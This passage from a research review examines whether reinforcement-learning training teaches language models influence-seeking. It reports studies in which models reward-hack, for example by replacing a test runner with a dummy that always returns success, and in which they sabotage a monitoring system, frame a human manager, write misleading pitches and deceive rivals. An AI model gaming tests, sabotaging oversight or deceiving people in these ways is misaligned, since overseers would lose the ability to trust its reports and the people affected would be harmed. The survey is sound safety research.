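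Training on insecure code is artificial, but Anthropic reported a similar effect from tasks it actually uses. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through invented documents, and then trained it on real coding environments. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

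Anthropic's models and training environments are private, so outside researchers have tried to reproduce the result with open ones. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on programming-contest problems with three loopholes. The models readily learned to hack when the prompt described the loopholes, but misalignment appeared inconsistently. The table covers the runs in which a model learned to hack after training on invented documents about the loopholes, with no hints in the prompt.

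| Model and run | Misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions | Sabotaged a new monitoring system | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

The last column is the most relevant to influence. The model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can then invent a violation. Both Olmo models did this significantly more often than models given the same training without loopholes, although the contest problems contained no rivals and offered no influence. A model can therefore become more willing to remove a human competitor without competition in its training tasks. We can't tell from this scenario why the models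 did so. Their motive may have been to make the programme grow, or they may have treated the expansion as another score to raise by cheating.

Yudelson and Ivanov got a different result from more varied training. They used a wide range of coding environments with more than a handful of distinct hacks, and never told the models that hacks existed. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, two large open models, found them anyway. One environment used many kinds of test so that no single trick would work on all of them. But every test still reported success by returning the number zero, and both models found a trick that exploited this. They replaced a program that ran the tests with a dummy that always returned zero. The researchers had varied almost everything about the tests, and the models found the part that stayed constant. (This trick did not become their main one, though the researchers think longer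 training might have made it so.)

Hacking spread to some new tasks. In a held-out environment where a model could get more processors than it was supposed to have, GPT-OSS hacked more and more as training on the other tasks continued. However, one of its main methods was to do long calculations in advance rather than take extra processors. Elsewhere, the models often tried one exploit and gave up. In a maze task, they seldom looked for an available file that revealed how to game the score. Training made essentially no difference on the six misalignment evaluations from Anthropic's study. Scores stayed around zero, except on one evaluation that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

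Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of hacks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a drive to maximize reward. This is consistent with the models having a mixture of narrow motives. It also counts against a simple reading of Mallen's argument, since greater variety did not produce a strong general motive. But almost all the environments involved software engineering, and the researchers acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too poorly tuned. Both models are capable of emergent misalignment, since they developed it when the researchers fine-tuned them directly on examples.

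What a model learns depends on the model as well as the training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned several models on examples of exploits, then gave them tasks without asking them to hack. GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the tasks, and Qwen under 5%.

### Rewarding the same act with a different meaning

If a model's motives depended only on what consistently correlated with reward, two models that earned reward through the same hacks would end up with similar motives. Inoculation prompting tests this prediction. Researchers add an instruction to the training prompts requesting or permitting the unwanted behaviour, then test the model without that instruction.

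Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. In some runs, they added a prompt stating that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this setting. The models learned to hack with or without the prompt. Models trained without the prompt became more misaligned on other evaluations, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. The same reward therefore taught models different things depending on what the rewarded act meant in its context.

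The effect extends beyond cheating. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits and applied them to other questions. When every training prompt included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model afterwards answered in English, though still often in capitals. Both habits had appeared in every training answer, and the added instruction determined which one generalized.

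The small model of rivals from the start helps to explain this. Let $c = 1$ when the instruction is present, and let the model's tendency to speak Spanish be

$$\hat y = vc + b$$

Training pushes $\hat y$ to 1, and the data again fix only the sum $v + b$. But a pretrained model already follows instructions, which means that $v$ starts at some value $v_0$ above zero. Gradient descent then divides the remaining error equally, and the part that becomes a default is

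$$b = \frac{1-v_0}{2}$$

If the model already obeys the instruction 90% of the time, only 0.05 goes into the default. Without any instruction, the model would have to learn all of the behaviour as its default, and $b$ would reach 1. Tan and colleagues give essentially this explanation in words, saying that an instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

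The formula predicts that an instruction protects the model better if it elicits the behaviour more strongly before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicitation strength and protection in four of five cases. In the fifth, the base model didn't follow the instructions at all. The formula exaggerates how much an irrelevant instruction protects the model. It predicts that an instruction with $v_0 = 0$ would still absorb half of the habit, but irrelevant prompts gave little or no protection in the experiments.

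Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on an ordinary spurious feature. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews on data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and the others had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to rate ambiance reviews higher restored most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Unlike invariant risk minimization, this needed no second environment, but someone had to know what the shortcut was.

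The meaning of a behavior apparently has to be available at the moment of training. Jose and Stastny tried to implant it beforehand by fine-tuning Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack, its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for a model that had read no such documents. When documents instead linked hacking to particular ethical views, models trained to hack did come to hold those views. Jose and Stastny infer that adding a new association is easier than overriding the existing one between cheating and bad character.

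This suggests that pretraining explains much of the effect. A model pretrained on text about cheats and villains may treat its own hacking as evidence of what kind of character it is supposed to be. Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment even after training on harmless but odd tastes in art and music, and a prompt that called the assistant malicious greatly reduced the misalignment. If character drives the effect, training that rewards a model for taking control might have very different results depending on whether the task presents this as a legitimate move in a game or as a betrayal.

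Some results don't fit this account as well. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse, using prompts that strongly condemned reward hacking in environments that still rewarded it. The models hacked less for a while and then returned to it, but they didn't become misaligned. The warnings never appeared in the models' reasoning, so the models may have learned to ignore them. Jose and Stastny also note that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

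### Habits that stay where they were learned

In the small formula, the habit remains even when an instruction absorbs it. The sum $v + b$ is still 1, so the behaviour should return when the instruction is given again. Dubiński and colleagues found that it often does, and that much weaker cues can also bring it back.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making money quickly in the maritime industry. When the prompt mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, the rate was 8.7%, compared with zero for a road trip.

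In a larger experiment, researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. They then asked general questions, with or without an instruction to format the answer like that code.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
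| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Including even a small share of ordinary conversation in the training data prevented misalignment in ordinary conversation, but the models remained misaligned on code even when that share was large. Training on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code produced the same pattern. The added variety had taught the models to limit their misbehavior to code.

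Inoculated models have a similar boundary, sometimes in an unexpected place. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes secure code could still bring out misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negating the inoculation prompt often has the same effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may explain why. It reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when it puts the model into an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than the wording does. Dubiński and colleagues found that training a model on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

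In Mallen's model, these confined habits are context-dependent motives. Mallen gives the example of an Anthropic model that sought to hack in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. Such a motive needs to be rewarded only in the training contexts where the model acts on it. If a model earned reward by gaining influence in market simulations and by being helpful everywhere else, it could keep both habits, and the cooperative tasks would do little to weaken its habit of seeking influence. Whether it then sought influence in a new task might depend on how much that task resembled a market.

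## Whether competition shared by many tasks is learned

Many training tasks have a request and a grader but no rival. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues observe in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) that developers train today's agents as if each acted alone, treating any other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Training is competitive in other senses, but not all of them support premise 3, that developers' tasks share a competitive structure in which influence helps.

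| Where the competition is | Can it shape the weights? | Can the model detect it? | Could the model gain by acting on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals inside a task, such as an opponent in a negotiation | Yes, through the reward | Yes, from the task itself | Yes |
| Scoring a model's attempts relative to one another | Yes, it sets the size and direction of each update | Not from the task, though the model may have read about such methods | Only if one attempt can affect another |
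| Developers choosing which model to keep or release | Indirectly, by deciding which weights remain in use and which models later ones imitate | Sometimes, if it recognizes an evaluation | Yes, by doing well on the evaluation |
| Firms competing for customers | Indirectly, by changing what developers reward | Only from text about the industry | Not during a task, unless customers' choices determine the reward |

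Choosing among finished models conveys very little information by itself. A developer who keeps the best of eight versions adds at most three bits, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers, while gradient descent corrects every weight at every step. The choice matters more when later models imitate the winner. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on moves from games won by leading models on a leaderboard. Any habit that helped those models win could pass to the small ones.

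Competition between firms affects a model through what the firms choose to reward. If customers prefer an assistant that flatters them, a firm may train its model to flatter, and the model can learn to do so without learning that the firm has competitors.

### Scoring attempts against one another

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, has a model attempt the same task several times. It then scores each attempt against the group:

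$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a coding model makes four attempts at a task with ten tests and earns one point for each test it passes.

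| Situation | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts | 4, 6, 6, 8 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Every attempt passes two more tests | 6, 8, 8, 10 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| The first attempt disables the fourth | 4, 6, 6, 0 | 0, 0.82, 0.82, −1.63 |
| All pass every test, and one earns a bonus of 0.1 | 10, 10, 10, 10.1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

The first two rows look like a contest, since only doing better than the other attempts counts. But because the attempts normally run separately, one can improve its advantage only by earning more reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, state the general principle: subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on an attempt's own actions makes training less noisy without changing what it favours on average. (GRPO's average includes the attempt's own reward, but with four attempts this only shrinks the difference by a quarter.)

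The third row shows how this could fail. If the attempts shared a server, one that sabotaged another would avoid a negative advantage, even though the group would pass fewer tests overall. Training could then reinforce sabotage. Keeping the attempts separate prevents this.

The last row matters more for influence. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a 1% bonus there a larger advantage than an attempt in the first row gets for passing twice as many tests as the worst attempt. If a model already solves a task every time and spare computing power adds a little reward, this scoring magnifies that small addition, even without a rival. Piche and colleagues subtract the average of the other attempts but don't divide, which avoids the magnification.

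### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two texts, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training reinforced the majority's choice. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives the results of the second method. GPT-4o flagged the texts counted as misleading.

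| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract pairs gains and harms from different runs, which makes the trade-off look more consistent than it is. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the run with that gain. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, and Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more readers. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography,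 deceptive marketing and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but election disinformation did not. The gains seem real, since human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches 56.2% of the time.

The model wrote both competing texts, each from the source material alone, and an audience judged them against each other. An audience that rated one pitch at a time might also reward invented details, so the results are better evidence about training a model to persuade than about making it compete. El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and stories, but always in the same three tasks. They did not test whether the models would mislead people when there was no audience to persuade.

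### What transfers from games

Games do make a rival part of the task. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. All three are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. One small model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks, none of which involve rivals, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. The methods it learned transferred unevenly. Late in training, it worked case by case in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions, but it calculated expected values in 78% of games and only 28% of solutions.

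The training in *GameSmith* is closer to the kind described in the argument about influence. A language model wrote 26 new games, giving 29 families in all. The boards, cards and rules varied, but fixed code made every game zero-sum. Learning from a larger model's play raised a small model's average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and playing against itself raised it further to 64.9. The benefit grew with the number of families. However, learning from the larger model on an equal amount of ordinary reasoning data instead raised the average to 60.8, so most of the gain didn't depend on training on competitive games.

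Both studies test transfer to tasks without rivals, but they measure skill rather than influence-seeking. A mathematics problem gives the model no opportunity to seek influence, so a better score does not show whether it would. A suitable follow-up would give the *GameSmith* model a solo task with spare computing power that earns no reward, and compare how much it uses with how much a model trained on ordinary reasoning data uses.

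He and colleagues also studied social behaviour, training models on three games in which most players try to identify a hidden minority. A small model's win rate against a stronger opponent rose from 57% to 81% on those games, and from 40% to 54% on three similar games it hadn't trained on. Its results in bluffing and social-strategy games did not change significantly, so the improvement did not extend to all competitive games. The model also learned to share information more openly, check claims against public evidence and coordinate votes with its teammates.

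The team also tested the models in conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a user. The models had just trained on games that reward lying when they play the hidden side. The conversations have no rival, so they test whether what the models learned carries over to settings without competition. If the models lied more in these conversations than before training, that would suggest that competition had taught them a general habit of deceiving. Even if they didn't lie more, they might still try to gain influence by honest means.

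Rewarding agents only for winning can be a poor way to teach them to influence others. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents only for their side's victory and found that progress was erratic. In one game the average reward reached 0.88 but ended at 0.38. Agents did learn to steer other players' votes when the reward measured that effect directly. Rewards for winning worked better for He and colleagues, possibly because their models first imitated stronger players. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) found minimal improvement when models negotiated under strictly competitive rewards. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments and the 2024 negotiation task always include other players, so they don't test whether what the agents learn transfers to solo tasks.

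### The same game with a different reward

Piche and colleagues kept the players and rules the same and changed only what training rewarded. In one of their games, two players divide ten coins. A hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors decides who values each coin at 10 and who values it at 1. The players can send each other a message before making their claims, and their combined earnings are highest if they tell the truth and give every coin to the player who values it more.

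When training rewarded each player for its own payoff, the models told the truth about their hands, then both claimed all the coins, averaging 27.5 points per round. When training rewarded the sum of both payoffs, they averaged 49.9. In both versions, another player had a claim to the coins in every round. The same condition therefore led to opposite behaviour, depending on how taking more affected the reward.

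The cooperative models were easy to exploit, averaging 17.5 points against greedy opponents, who averaged 50.6. A third method reinforced helping the other player after rounds that went well for the model, and did the reverse after rounds that went badly. Most models trained this way cooperated with each other and held back when an opponent was greedy, but two of the eight training runs still produced greedy models. All these tests had two players, so they can't show what a greedy model does alone.

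### Competing without training for it

Models can also behave competitively the first time they meet a rival. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), language models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, with no instructions about honesty. Of their 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. The odds of a model sending such an email were 1.65 times as high after it received one and 1.58 times as high when its stock was low, which would not happen if the behavior were a fixed default. The paper also compares these models with models running a business alone, but only on profit, so the effect of rivals on honesty is unknown.

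*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) similarly reports hostile behaviour when models debate under competitive pressure. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues let models bidding for contracts rewrite their own instructions after a round. One model's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 52% to 68%. Deceptive strategies also worked in nine new scenarios, but all nine were also contests for a client. The weights never changed, so these agents had written a tactic into their instructions rather than acquired a motive through training.

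Barkett's experiment on status measured only deference to a rank that the experimenter assigned. Two copies of a model rated film reviews and could revise their ratings after seeing each other's. When the prompt called one a senior expert and the other a junior trainee, the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. Neither copy could gain or lose rank, so the result isn't evidence of a learned drive for status. Titles also mattered less than ability, since a weaker model paired with a stronger one deferred in 78% of trials whichever title it had.

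*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that emergent misalignment weakened in all twelve settings it tested as prompts moved further from the training data. It measured this distance in the model's internal representations before that training. If influence-seeking spreads in the same way, a habit learned in market simulations should appear in purchasing decisions long before it appears in proofreading.

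### Natural selection or domestication

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) describes competition that arises outside the training tasks. He argues that AI systems, like organisms, will vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, so natural selection will act on them. In his view, companies and armies that give capable AIs more freedom will beat more cautious ones, so AIs that deceive people and gather power will tend to spread. Such an AI is selfish in the sense that it promotes its own spread at others' expense, whatever its developers intended.

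Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that people choose which AIs to build and copy, much as breeders choose which animals to mate. Breeders can compete fiercely and still produce gentle dogs, because buyers want gentle dogs. A fiercely competitive market for AI might likewise favour obedience. Friederich and Boudry agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

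Domestication is the better description of current training, but breeders can select only for what they can observe. El and Zou's simulated customers presumably didn't want a watch case with an invented description, yet their choices helped reinforce misleading pitches. Unlike a dog, a capable model might also recognize an evaluation and behave well only until it ends. Hendrycks's argument is stronger as a prediction of which systems people will deploy than as an account of what gradient descent puts into the weights, because markets select among a few finished models.

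### Service and approval are constant too

If training encodes whatever its tasks have in common, it should also encode helping the user and earning human approval, which appear in more of training than rivals do. Anyone who expects a model to learn influence-seeking because it is constant across tasks needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't predict a helpful model.

A variant of the earlier model with fifty tasks shows how much frequency matters. The right output is 1 in every task, and the model predicts

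$$\hat y_k = u + v z_k + w_k$$

where $u$ is the weight on service, which helps in every task, and $v$ is the weight on influence. The number $z_k$ is 1 if influence would help in task $k$ and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the weight on the task's private feature. Gradient descent from zero gives these contributions to the output in tasks where influence helps:

| Share of tasks where influence helps | Service | Influence |
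|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 90% | 86% | 14% |
| 50% | 96% | 4% |
| 10% | 98% | 2% |

Influence loses most of its share when it is absent from a tenth of the tasks. Those tasks keep increasing the weight on service, which leaves little error for influence to correct in the other tasks.

This can reverse if influence is much easier to extract than service. If the signal for service is only a tenth as strong as the signal for influence, and influence helps in half the tasks, then in the tasks where it helps, influence contributes 76% and service 21%. For a language model, though, service is probably easier to extract, because the request is in the prompt, whereas influence takes a different form in each task. Zhang and colleagues' agents also had trouble learning from victories alone how to sway a group.

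Service usually brings most of the reward as well. An agent that controls the server but leaves the program broken fails the tests. But once a model reliably does what users ask, as in the last row of the GRPO example, its attempts no longer differ in how well they serve users, and a small extra reward from influence can dominate the updates. Human approval could counteract this if graders notice and penalize an agent that takes more access than it needs. If they don't notice, approval and influence can increase together. Approval is also an imperfect stand-in for service, because a model can earn it by pleasing the grader, as the research on reward-seeking found.

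There is some evidence that good habits carry over to settings with other agents. *When Agents Collude* (2026) describes simulated insider trading in which groups of models misbehaved more than single ones. General honesty training reduced the deception, even though that training included nothing like this setting.

The main reply to the symmetry objection is that influence may also help with service and approval. An assistant with more computing power, wider permissions and more say over a project can often do more for its user. Influence would then help in every task, as in the first row of the table, and the model could learn it alongside service. But this reply does not depend on competition, because it rests on Bostrom's point that power is useful for almost any aim, which varied solo tasks would support just as well.

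An agent that wants influence only as a means of helping also has a reason to give it up when the user objects. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a sceptical review, points out that goals can be misaligned in minor ways. To conclude that AI systems with misaligned goals would disempower people, one would have to show that they would care far too little about avoiding it, which doesn't follow from their having learned that influence is useful.

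Learning to serve the user is hardest to distinguish from learning to compete when the user has rivals. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained agents to protect their user's interests against one opponent, and they did about as well against an opponent they had never met. An agent that negotiates hard out of loyalty and one that likes to win would earn the same reward in most such tasks. Their rewards would differ only if training included cases where the user is better off when the agent gives way.
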